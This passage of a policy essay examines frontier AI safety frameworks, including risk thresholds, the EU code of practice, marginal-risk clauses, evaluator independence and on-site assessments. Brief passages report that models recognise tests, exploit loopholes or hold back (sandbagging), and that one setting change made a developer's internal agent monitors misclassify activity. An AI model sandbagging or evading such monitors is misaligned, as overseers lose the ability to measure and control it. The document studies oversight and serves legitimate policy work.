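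The common rule sets the threshold at five times the earlier rate of progress for at least three months. Progress is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's best score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. That is about 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4, which is below the threshold.

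An advantage of the calculation is that it is simple enough for outsiders to repeat. But the threshold is only as strict as the least demanding company's. A rate of 2.7 times the trend already exceeds the doubling in Anthropic's text, and would meet that part of Anthropic's threshold if the company expected the rate to last for a year. The index also shows an acceleration only after it has happened, and a company could delay a release to lower the apparent rate, so an agency would need access to results from unreleased models.

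| Domain | Proposed common threshold | Feasible now? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Completing the simulated attack | Provisionally | Measurements of real attacks and of how well safeguards work |
| Biological weapons | None yet | No | A test of the whole process, and expert estimates for the physical stages |
| Automated AI research | Five times the trend for three months | Yes, according to Anterola and colleagues | Evidence that AI itself caused the acceleration |

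### More than 50 people or $1 billion

American legislators have already set one half of a risk threshold, the severity. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Several other proposals use the same definition. In the California law, the harm must come from a single incident.

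Some invented cases show how far this goes, assuming in each that a model contributed materially.

| Case | Does it meet the California definition? |
|---|---|
| A chemical attack kills 30 people and seriously injures 25 | Yes, with 55 people harmed |
| One cyberattack destroys property worth $1.2 billion | Yes |
| 100,000 unconnected frauds cost their victims $20,000 each | No, although the total is $2 billion |
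| A model raises the yearly chance of a deadly pandemic from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 | The harm is severe enough, but the definition contains no figure for likelihood |

The definition gives every developer the same minimum scale of disaster to plan for. It also excludes harm that builds up through many small incidents, which accounts for most of the cyber damage in Anterola and colleagues' estimate. They compare an annual total with the $1 billion figure, but acknowledge that this is a rough reference point, not a test of whether a model meets the legal definition.

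The larger omission is that the definition sets no limit on likelihood. In the pandemic case, a developer could accept a one in 100 chance each year, or one in a million, and cite the same definition. Legislators had some reason to leave the likelihood open, since agreeing that 51 deaths would be a catastrophe is much easier than agreeing on what chance of one is acceptable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, notes that experts disagree on the probability of severe harm from AI.

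The word "materially" is also open to argument. If an attacker used a chatbot to summarise articles already in a library, a court would have to decide how much the model had contributed. That depends on what the attacker could have done otherwise, and the numbers in the definition do not specify which alternative to compare against.

The definition also does not distinguish an attack that harms 51 people from one that kills 51 million. A single likelihood limit for every event that meets the definition would be too strict for the smaller attack or far too loose for the larger one. An agency would need several limits, with lower ones for greater harm. It would also have to decide what scale of attack its tests should cover. Anterola and colleagues' outline for a biological floor concentrates on mass-casualty attacks, so a model could stay below such a floor and still help with a smaller attack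 that meets the legal definition.

### When a competitor's model already poses the risk

Even a precise limit can lose its effect if developers are allowed to choose what they compare their models with. Some company policies, such as the second version of Anthropic's, contain a marginal-risk clause that lets the developer relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly dangerous model without those safeguards.

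Developers have a serious argument for these clauses. In the invented example, suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model that gives attackers the same 6 in a million chance of success. Attackers blocked by the careful developer's safeguards can use the rival's model instead, so those safeguards no longer prevent much of the added risk. They still cost money and frustrate legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions the filters refuse. Google DeepMind similarly says its framework will only reduce risk effectively for society if other developers provide similar protection, and OpenAI also considers other developers' behaviour when it judges how much risk its own model adds.

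The argument is strongest when the rival's model is just as capable, easy to find and impossible to withdraw. It is weaker when the rival could still fix its model, because a second unprotected model would reduce the pressure to do so. Another weakness is that some attackers will use whichever product they already know.

A more fundamental problem is that the baseline moves if developers always compare a new model with those already on the market. Each release can then raise an attacker's chance of success by 0.2 in a million and stay within the limit of 0.0001 a year. Twenty such releases would raise the chance from 2 to 6 in a million and add 0.002 a year, twenty times the limit, although no single developer had exceeded it. A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI. However,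 a marginal-risk clause can reintroduce the moving baseline.

The AI Office discussed marginal-risk clauses with the EU Code's signatories on 17 July 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office told them they could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards on evidence and procedure. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* gives the same account in slightly softer terms. A signatory may therefore still be able to use such a clause to justify a risk that would otherwise be unacceptable.

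How much this weakens the Code depends on what the AI Office accepts as exceptional. Competitors routinely release powerful models, so a release alone can hardly count. The developer should at least have to show that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that attackers can get it, and that relaxing the safeguards would add little harm measured from a fixed baseline. Developers rarely have a competitor's unpublished test results, but the Office could check a claim about another signatory's model against that model's Model Report. If the rival hasn't signed the Code, the Office would have to rely on public evidence, use its legal powers to obtain information, or test the model itself.

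## How detailed the requirements are and how they are updated

The AI Office limited marginal-risk clauses to exceptional circumstances, and it will have to interpret that phrase case by case. A list of permitted circumstances would have been easier to apply but would have missed any the Office had not thought of. A government writing a framework faces this choice between general wording and a specific list with every requirement, and must also decide who can change the wording when the technology changes.

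### Principles and rules

A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule because it forbids a specific behaviour. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle because drivers have to work out what it means and the police have to judge each case. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to frontier AI. A principle might be that frontier systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol.

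With specific rules, companies know in advance what they may do, and officials can check compliance cheaply. But rules go out of date, and a company can obey a rule's wording while defeating the rule's purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran cleanly during official tests but not on the road. Broad principles last longer and leave developers room to invent better safeguards, but they cost more to enforce, and a regulator may treat similar companies differently.

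Most requirements fall between the two, and one law can be precise about some duties and vague about others. The detail can come from legislation, agency regulations, or voluntary standards, each usually more specific than the one before. A parliament might require developers to secure their models, an agency might then require a security plan, and a standards body might describe suitable encryption.

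How specific a requirement should be depends partly on how well people understand the risk and whether they know how to reduce it. Legal certainty and developers' incentives also matter. Schuett and colleagues decide who should add the detail by asking who has the expertise, how often the requirement will need changing, and whose interests match the public's. They warn that a regulator may regret delegating to an industry-dominated standards body, particularly if the regulator cannot take the task back.

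They then apply these questions to the nine practices in the British government's 2023 guidance:

| Practice | How specific for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Abstract | Thresholds are new, and experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate |
| Model evaluations | Abstract | Developers know best how to bring out their own models' abilities |
| Reporting to government and others | Quite specific | Officials know what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
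| Security of model weights | In the middle | Experts know a lot about attackers but less about attacks specific to AI |
| Reporting of vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws in models | Software companies have established methods, but nobody may know how to fix a model |
| Labels for AI-generated material | Rather specific | Other fields have standards that developers can adapt |
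| Research on risks | Abstract | Researchers disagree about priorities |
| Preventing misuse | Quite abstract | The best techniques keep changing |
| Control of training data | Abstract | Nobody fully understands what risks the data can create |

Responsible capability scaling is the practice of having a company safety policy. An abstract requirement would tell developers to have such a policy and describe its purpose and main parts. A specific requirement would set the capability thresholds and prescribe which tests to run and when. Schuett and colleagues thought in 2024 that legislators, regulators and standards bodies all lacked the expertise and inside information to write specific requirements, and might be unable to revise them fast enough. Schuett and colleagues wanted regulators to concentrate on supervising the policies that companies wrote, but thought legislation could be at least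 as specific as the commitments companies had made in Seoul.

The EU Code largely follows this pattern. It sets reporting deadlines in days, lists security measures but accepts substitutes, and lets developers decide where to set risk tiers. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the paper, helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, which may explain the resemblance.

For frontier AI as a whole, Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start mostly with principles, have regulators and outside organisations supervise developers closely, and urgently build up government expertise. They suggest it might make sense for some regulators to work permanently in developers' offices. The requirements should probably become more specific over time. A government that adopted only the principles would be ignoring most of this advice, and without close supervision, developers could interpret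 the principles as they liked.

The recommendation depends on several assumptions, including that regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. This seems right for methods, since an official can see that a company tested its model carelessly without knowing how to design the perfect test. But to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the official needs a limit to compare it with, and the Code doesn't contain one.

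Another assumption is that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this could support either principles or rules. A company that wants to spend less on safety will interpret principles in its own favor and look for loopholes in rules.

American nuclear regulation began with specific requirements for power plants. These were burdensome and still failed to prevent major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island, so from the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission relied more on principles. Some researchers recommend the opposite order for AI, starting with principles and adding specific rules later. Nuclear regulators began with more expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators have started with less expertise than the industry, so they have a stronger reason to wait before writing detailed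 rules.

### Protecting model weights, written three ways

Here is one requirement at three levels of detail. The wording and figures are invented.

| Form | Requirement | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Protect model weights adequately against theft | The company considers ordinary office security adequate, and nobody challenges this until someone steals the weights |
| Required process | Identify likely attackers, choose defences, have outsiders test them every year and report the results | The company leaves foreign governments off its list, so the testers never imitate one |
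| Precise rule | Encrypt stored weights with 256-bit keys, and let no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the servers that use them | An insider copies the weights from a running machine, where they are not encrypted, and stays under the daily limit |

The daily limit shows how a precise rule can become less effective even if no one breaks it. Suppose the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes when the regulator writes the rule. A thief who uses the whole allowance each day needs 100 days to copy them, which gives the company a good chance of noticing. If engineers then compress the weights to a quarter of their size, the theft takes 25 days. If the company's next model is equally dangerous but takes up only 100 gigabytes, copying it takes 10 days.

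The same limit could also be far too strict for a company with many customers. If a million people each receive 10 kilobytes of text a day, that text uses up the entire allowance.

A better rule would require the company to limit outgoing data so that stealing a usable copy takes at least 100 days. The company would have to tighten the limit as models shrank, so the regulator would not have to rewrite the rule for every model. Someone would still have to judge how small a usable copy could be, and the company would need another way to serve its customers.

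The Code combines all three forms. It has a general security goal, a process for deciding which attackers to defend against, and a list of measures that includes 256-bit encryption. The list gives officials specific measures to check. Developers can replace a listed measure, so they are not required to use an outdated one, but the AI Office then has to decide whether the replacement is as good as the original.

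Governments also have an advantage over many developers in security. Schuett and colleagues point out that national security agencies have experience, some of it classified, with sophisticated attackers, including other states. They think regulators could use this knowledge to write effective requirements. The Code's drafters could therefore have justified more detail on state hackers than on biology tests, but they let each company decide whether to defend against states.

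### From performance indicators to "state of the art"

The Code's drafters had to make the same choice in public, and by March 2025 they had dropped key performance indicators (KPIs), which are set measures of a company's performance. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs told readers not to expect any KPIs in the final text. They had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

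A KPI might have required a model to refuse 99% of a fixed set of 1,000 dangerous questions. A developer could pass by training the model on those questions, and the model might still answer them if they were reworded. The chairs wanted measures that companies could not easily get around but that were specific enough for companies to know how to comply. One way to prevent workarounds was to avoid unnecessary metrics that stand in for the real goal. Removing the KPIs helped with this, but made it harder to show companies how to comply.

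The chairs received 427 submissions in the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. In the third draft, they suggested that the Code could stay current by referring to sources that change, such as incident databases, lists of known risks, technical standards and guidance from the AI Office. Developers would have to follow these sources, and the drafters would not need to amend the Code each time one changed.

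The European Commission's final text relies heavily on the phrase "state of the art". A company must keep its Framework state of the art after the first version. Signatories also accept that they will often need state-of-the-art safety measures, unless something less advanced can conclusively rule out the risk. If a developer shows that a cheaper method is just as safe, the text encourages others to consider adopting it.

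In principle, the phrase "state of the art" allows requirements to rise without being redrafted. Suppose one company publishes a filter that stops twice as many jailbreaks as existing filters and costs no more to run. Within a year, a competitor still using an old filter would struggle to call its safeguards state of the art. Under a KPI based on the old filters, the competitor could have kept using its filter.

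But this depends on companies sharing what they know. If the inventor describes the filter only in its confidential Model Report to the AI Office, competitors will not learn about it. EU law restricts what the Office can pass on, so it could hardly criticise a competitor for not using a secret technique. The inventor might prefer secrecy, since competitors could otherwise use the filter for free.

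The phrase is much less useful for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Engineers can test which of two filters stops more jailbreaks, but calling a one in 10,000 chance of disaster more advanced than a one in 1,000 chance is mainly a value judgement. Companies and officials will probably look at where leading developers put their tiers, and industry practice could then set the minimum.

The text itself sets some obligations, such as the rule against releasing a model while its risks are unacceptable, so these do not depend on industry practice. That rule did not change when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as a "minimum standard of practice", which fits these fixed obligations better than the tiers. To keep "state of the art" from sinking to whatever companies find convenient, the AI Office will have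 to state its own view of what the phrase requires.

### Adding detail after adoption

The AI Office can do this without reopening the Code, because signatories accept that they must interpret the safety chapter in line with any guidance the Office issues on the AI Act. They also accept that they should read the text with its purpose in mind, since AI develops quickly.

Signatories can work out the details of the Code in the Signatory Taskforce, formed on 30 January 2026. According to the European Commission, they set it up to apply the Code consistently, and the AI Office chairs it. CADE reports that at the fourth meeting, in July, the Office presented ways to use data on how people use a released model. This data can reveal risks that tests before release missed. The Code already requires monitoring after release, and the presentation helped companies understand how to do it.

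These meetings let officials respond to a problem within months. They also give the companies a regular chance to influence how the regulator interprets the Code. Independent researchers and the public, who could comment on the drafts or at least read them, have less chance to object to an interpretation that develops in the Taskforce. Publishing each interpretation with its reasons would reduce this imbalance without slowing the work much.

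In March 2026, the Taskforce discussed pooled forecasts of when models will reach higher risk tiers. The Code lets a company use forecasts made with other developers for the estimate required in its Framework.

Suppose three companies expect to reach a tier in 5, 8 and 24 months. The median is 8 months, so the company that expects to take 24 months would have to explain why. It might have a good reason, such as a plan to build only small models. The median could also mislead a company that is about to begin an unusually large training run and should expect to reach the tier sooner than the others.

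A larger difficulty is that the companies set their own tiers. If one company's tier means helping a novice make a known pathogen and another's means helping an expert design a new one, the median of their forecasts is meaningless. To pool forecasts, signatories would have to agree on a common description of at least some capabilities. The AI Office could then ask why a company's own tier differed from that description, so pooling forecasts could make tiers more consistent even though the Code doesn't require consistency.

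Official publications can add detail too. On 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the Code came out, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, which covers responsibility for managing risk within a company. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. This measure divides responsibility among the people who manage the risks, monitor them, oversee the process and check that it works.

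The report follows the ordinary methods of EU legal interpretation by considering the measure's wording and purpose, the surrounding text, and related law. It also applies the principle that a legal provision should have a practical effect, and draws on good practice in other safety-critical industries. It then sets priorities for carrying out all three measures in Commitment 8 and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

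A checklist makes a broad requirement easier to follow and check, but it also brings back some of the weaknesses of precise rules. For example, a company could appoint someone to every role on paper and still let the head of research overrule them all. The checklist doesn't amend the Code, so a company could presumably depart from it with a good explanation. Such a report also has less certain legal weight than formal AI Office guidance.

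Company responsibilities were a sensible place to add detail early, because banks, airlines and other industries have long experience assigning them. Risk tiers have a greater effect on whether a dangerous model reaches the public, but officials have much less experience setting them. If the Office adds detail only where it is easy, the most important parts of the Code, such as the risk tiers, will remain the least precise.

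Changing the Code itself takes longer. The AI Act provides for regular reviews, and the chairs recommended holding them at a fixed interval, "such as every 2 years", which would put the first regular review around July 2027. The Commission had not adopted this timetable when the chairs proposed it. The chairs' statement, included in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, also calls for emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but only in very rare cases.

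The two-year interval between reviews of the Code is more reasonable than it sounds, because a company must review its own Framework at least once a year. But according to the third draft, signatories would still need to sign any update, so a company could refuse a stricter version if the final Code works the same way. The chairs were worried that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier and working out what they meant for the Office's work. They recommended a special unit for this, since regular reviews are of little use if officials don't know what has changed.

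### Whether rules age too fast

One objection to detailed government frameworks is that AI changes too quickly for them. A measurement problem at METR is a good test of this objection. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

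Six months earlier, METR's template for the Code had set a tier at machine learning projects that take experts 40 hours. The time-horizon tests cover a wider range of work, so they would not be enough on their own to determine whether a model had reached that tier. But anyone applying the tier would need enough tasks of around 40 hours, and METR's experience shows how easily models can become too capable for a set of tests to measure.

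Suppose a regulator had set a binding time-horizon limit of 40 hours and required developers to test models on a fixed set of tasks, few of them longer than 16 hours. If a new model completes nearly all of them, the test cannot show whether its time horizon is 17 hours or 60. The developer can truthfully report that it has no evidence of a breach, so the regulator can no longer enforce the limit, even though 40 hours might still be a sensible one.

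This is strong evidence against writing a particular test into law, but weaker evidence against detailed requirements in general, because procedures usually go out of date more slowly than numbers. METR changed the figure in its AI research tier within three months, but the Code's requirement to have a tier above the model's current level did not change. The Code also uses much the same sequence of thresholds, tests and pauses as the British guidance of 2023.

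The regulator could have written a procedure for this problem too. For example, it could have required that if a model completes more than a hypothetical threshold of 90% of the tasks in a test, the developer must either find harder tasks or presume that the model has reached the tier. The threshold would not need to change each time models improved, because it would apply to tasks of any difficulty.

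Harder tests would cost developers little by the standards of frontier AI. Timing three experts on each of 30 tasks lasting 40 hours would take 3,600 hours of work. At $150 an hour, this would come to $540,000, plus the cost of designing the tasks. The delay could matter more than the expense, because a company that had to wait two months for new tests might lose customers to a competitor. The wait would also have achieved little if the model turned out to be well below the tier.

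Procedures can also become outdated. The Code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, but a laboratory trial with human volunteers can take much longer. Tests also become less informative if models learn to recognise them and perform below their actual ability. A requirement for careful testing would still apply, but officials would have to notice that the tests no longer worked.

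Some numbers are unavoidable because a law has to specify which companies it covers. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That threshold covered only a handful of models when the Act passed, but in their July 2025 statement, the chairs cited estimates that it would cover hundreds within a few years. They wanted the Commission to use its powers to update the threshold, give developers a quick way to contest the presumption, and consider measures other than computing power. In the United States, an agency would usually have to go through a formal rulemaking process to change a binding number.

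## Checking whether developers comply

Most of a safety framework is harder for officials to check than a reporting deadline, because the evidence is inside the company and the people who hold it usually want to release the model. A supervisor has to establish whether the framework is adequate, whether the company followed it, and whether the test results behind its decisions are sound. All three checks are necessary because a company could follow a framework whose thresholds no model will ever reach, or run sound tests and then ignore the results.

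| What the supervisor must establish | Evidence | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework is adequate | The text, the thresholds and the reasons for them | Everyone, if the company publishes it, and the AI Office for Code signatories |
| The company followed it | Records of decisions, access logs, monitoring data, accounts from staff | Mainly the company and any auditors or evaluators it lets in |
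| The test results are sound | Test set-ups, full transcripts, versions of the model without safeguards | The company and its chosen evaluators, while the AI Office gets a report with some samples |

### Scoring the texts

The text of a developer's framework is the easiest part for outsiders to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria. The researchers, from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, took the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is that the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, for instance as a number of deaths or a described scenario.

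The researchers score each criterion at one of seven levels from 0% to 100%. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four areas that count equally. Anthropic, for example, scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in the four areas, for 34% overall.

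| Area | Median of the twelve | Highest company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8%. The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision any of the twelve companies wrote for each criterion.

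The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and the researchers themselves call it aspirational. The gap between 18% and 54% is better evidence that companies could do more, because it measures them only against what other developers have already promised. But some of those promises may have been easy to make. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the researchers considered the frontier leaders, and a company with weaker models may never have to act on an ambitious commitment.

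The results on verification are the most troubling for a supervisor. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a tolerable risk in terms that outsiders could check. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and none of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

The study is a seriously limited measure of safety. Stelling and colleagues took the documents at face value, although xAI had released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework led readers to expect. They also checked only whether a process was present, not how good it was, so a company could earn marks for a capability threshold that was far too high.

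The scores also depend on judgement and on the choice of evidence. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but the website AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the framework texts, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced, and leaves out the separate document that Anthropic wrote for its legal duties. A regulator could use a similar checklist to find gaps in a framework, but a high score would not be a good reason to approve one.

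Developers also revise their frameworks. In August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give them unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version of its framework referred only to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or weakened a promise.

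*Silent Revision* (2026) tests how well developers explain such changes. It compares every public version of twelve frameworks with the companies' own accounts of their revisions, and finds that readers could identify few of the material changes from those accounts. It also finds that the omissions were not random. The paper criticises both the EU Code and California's law for requiring only the revised document. This is a little unfair to the Code, which also requires a changelog, but the changelog goes to the AI Office and the public may never see it. Comparing the two versions line by line is one of the easiest checks available to officials who have both.

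### Whether the company followed its framework

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes the effectiveness of these frameworks as uncertain. Outsiders have done little to assess compliance because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and there are no standardised external audits, so nobody outside the companies has enough evidence to say whether the frameworks work well or badly. The report also cites research that found companies had kept some earlier voluntary commitments much better than others.

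Some developers have promised audits, but the scope varies. G42 committed to a yearly external audit of compliance. OpenAI promised outside checks of its security controls, but not of whether it follows its framework as a whole. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that the right executives had signed a risk assessment before a release, but would not be asked to judge the quality of the assessment.

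Under the Code, signatories must also assign responsibility for what the European Commission calls risk assurance, which internal audit would normally handle. An internal auditor can see much more than an outsider but is still an employee. The company's annual review of its own framework has the same weakness, because the AI Office learns from it only about breaches that the company has found and chosen to describe. A new Illinois law goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor each year.

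### Whether the test results are sound

Bengio and colleagues report that testing models before release has become harder because models now more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. As a result, testers could miss a dangerous ability.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, says it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, adds that results vary for more reasons when evaluators test systems of several agents rather than a single model.

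A supervisor should treat reassuring test results with more suspicion than alarming ones. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability to do it, provided the scoring is correct. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the testers did not try hard enough or that the model held back.

Faulty tests are hard to spot from a summary. The Code entitles the AI Office to at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Suppose a software fault prevented the model from using its tools in 10% of the runs, and the company counted those runs as failures. Five random samples would have only a 41% chance of including at least one of them. With 30 samples, the chance would be 96%. The Office can ask for more than five, and for an important result it probably should. It also has to trust that the company drew the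 samples at random.

### Independent external evaluators

The Code addresses this problem mainly by requiring signatories to have qualified, independent outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company can go without outside evaluators only if it has shown that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it could not find any after reasonable efforts.

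A company might well fail to find a suitable evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) reported that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and that a lack of technical standards led them to work inconsistently. A developer could search honestly and fail because every suitable evaluator was busy, or it could fail because it offered only two weeks' notice and poor terms. To tell which had happened, the AI Office would need to know whom the company approached, when, and what it offered.

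When evaluators come in, the company must give them adequate access. This access can include the model's internal calculations, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

The Code does not specify how independent an evaluator must be, but the AI Office has started to define this. On 15 July 2026, it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Office wants to score evaluators on qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the field, have the skills to assess systemic risk, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants were broadly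 positive but raised questions and concerns. They also suggested criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence. The Office published its replies in October as its current views, which may change.

Whether an evaluator qualifies may depend on how the Office combines its scores. For example, a hypothetical evaluator might have excellent biologists but earn 70% of its income from one developer. The biologists' skill could make up for the financial dependence if the Office adds the scores together, but the evaluator would fail if the Office sets a minimum for each criterion. Strict minimums would be better for credibility but would shrink an already small pool of evaluators.

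The Office chose the participants for their experience in evaluating models or their standing in AI governance. That was a sensible way to find expertise, but many probably belong to the kind of organisation the system would score, and established evaluators would benefit from criteria that newcomers would struggle to meet. The proposal also covers only evaluators hired by developers. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop excluded the experts whom the Commission may appoint itself, who must meet separate criteria under the AI Act.

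### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators have so far tested models over an internet connection. These tests can show what a model can do, but not how the developer supervises the copies its own staff use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving independent evaluators employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents, usually while they work in the developer's offices. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already work on site.

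METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing a single setting caused the company's software to misclassify an agent's activity, which made the monitors much less likely to examine it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A remote evaluator would probably have missed it. This is the best evidence so far for working on site, though it comes from one person's examination of part of one company's systems.

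The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these conditions, a developer should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. Developers should also host several evaluation organisations, and evaluators should keep full editorial control and be open about their methods and access.

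Those conditions would still allow a fixed fee, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract has some reason to be lenient, even if no payment depends on its findings. NPR describes the relationship between evaluators and companies as lopsided, with potential conflicts of interest and no uniform rules.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would first cover how the company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models behave as intended throughout development. Developers could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the company's board. Once the practice matured, unresolved concerns would also go to a government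 body.

Developers can reasonably object that on-site evaluators may overhear trade secrets and later work for a competitor, although evaluators could agree to wait before taking such a job, as some American bank examiners must. Evaluators' notes could also end up in court. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary assessments could expose well-meaning companies to such risks while protecting those that refuse to take part. This is a strong argument for making assessments compulsory.

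The paper also mentions exit clauses, meant to make developers more comfortable, that would let a company withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. A company would be most tempted to use such a clause when the findings were bad. A supervisor should give little weight to an assessment that the company could have cancelled, unless the evaluator can at least announce that the company withdrew.

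On 27 November 2026, the AI Office invited proposals for a workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* covers many of the open questions, including who could grade embedded evaluators, whether they should see models that a developer uses only internally, and on what grounds the developer could delay publication. It also raises the possibility of rotating individual evaluators because they might grow too close to the staff they work with.

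The Code often requires state-of-the-art methods, and the Office wants expert opinion on what the state of the art is. The workshop will not create any duties, but if several leading developers host evaluators and the results are useful, a signatory that refuses to host them may eventually have to explain why its own methods are as good.

### Public testing bodies

Public bodies can also test models themselves. CAISI, the American centre within NIST, does this under voluntary agreements with developers. Its predecessor signed the first two agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to get access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute also relies on developers agreeing to give it access to unreleased models.

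CAISI has a small budget for this work. Congress allocated it $10 million of NIST's latest appropriation, according to an April letter to House appropriators from the advocacy group ARI (2026). NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) lists the current figure as $11.0 million, with a planned increase to $28.0 million in the 2027 fiscal year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported.

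Even the larger sum would pay for only limited testing. Timing experts on 30 new tasks of 40 hours each would cost about $540,000 at the rates assumed earlier. CAISI's whole current budget would cover about 20 such sets of tasks, with nothing left for staff or computing. NIST also describes the increase as a way to speed up innovation and spread American AI abroad. Testing can serve those aims, but they don't include checking whether companies keep their safety promises.

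There are no comparable current figures for the AI Office's safety team or the UK institute, and no headcount for CAISI. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reports that the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to a Scientific Panel for two years. The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities on matters such as systemic risks and evaluation methods, but it can't replace full-time staff who read every Model Report.

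The three bodies can save effort by sharing methods. The UK, the United States and the EU belong to a ten-member international network of public evaluation bodies, which completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members also discussed the difficulties of evaluating AI agents. If all three used the same methods, a developer would also find it harder to dismiss a bad result as one agency's mistake.

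Most of what these bodies could learn still depends on the developer:

| Task | Without the developer's cooperation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Test a released model | Use the public version, with its safeguards on | Use a version with few safeguards |
| Test an unreleased model | Not possible | Test it before release |
| Check the company's own tests | Read whatever it has published | Examine set-ups and transcripts, and question the testers |
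| Check how it supervises internal agents | Not possible | Inspect the live monitoring systems |

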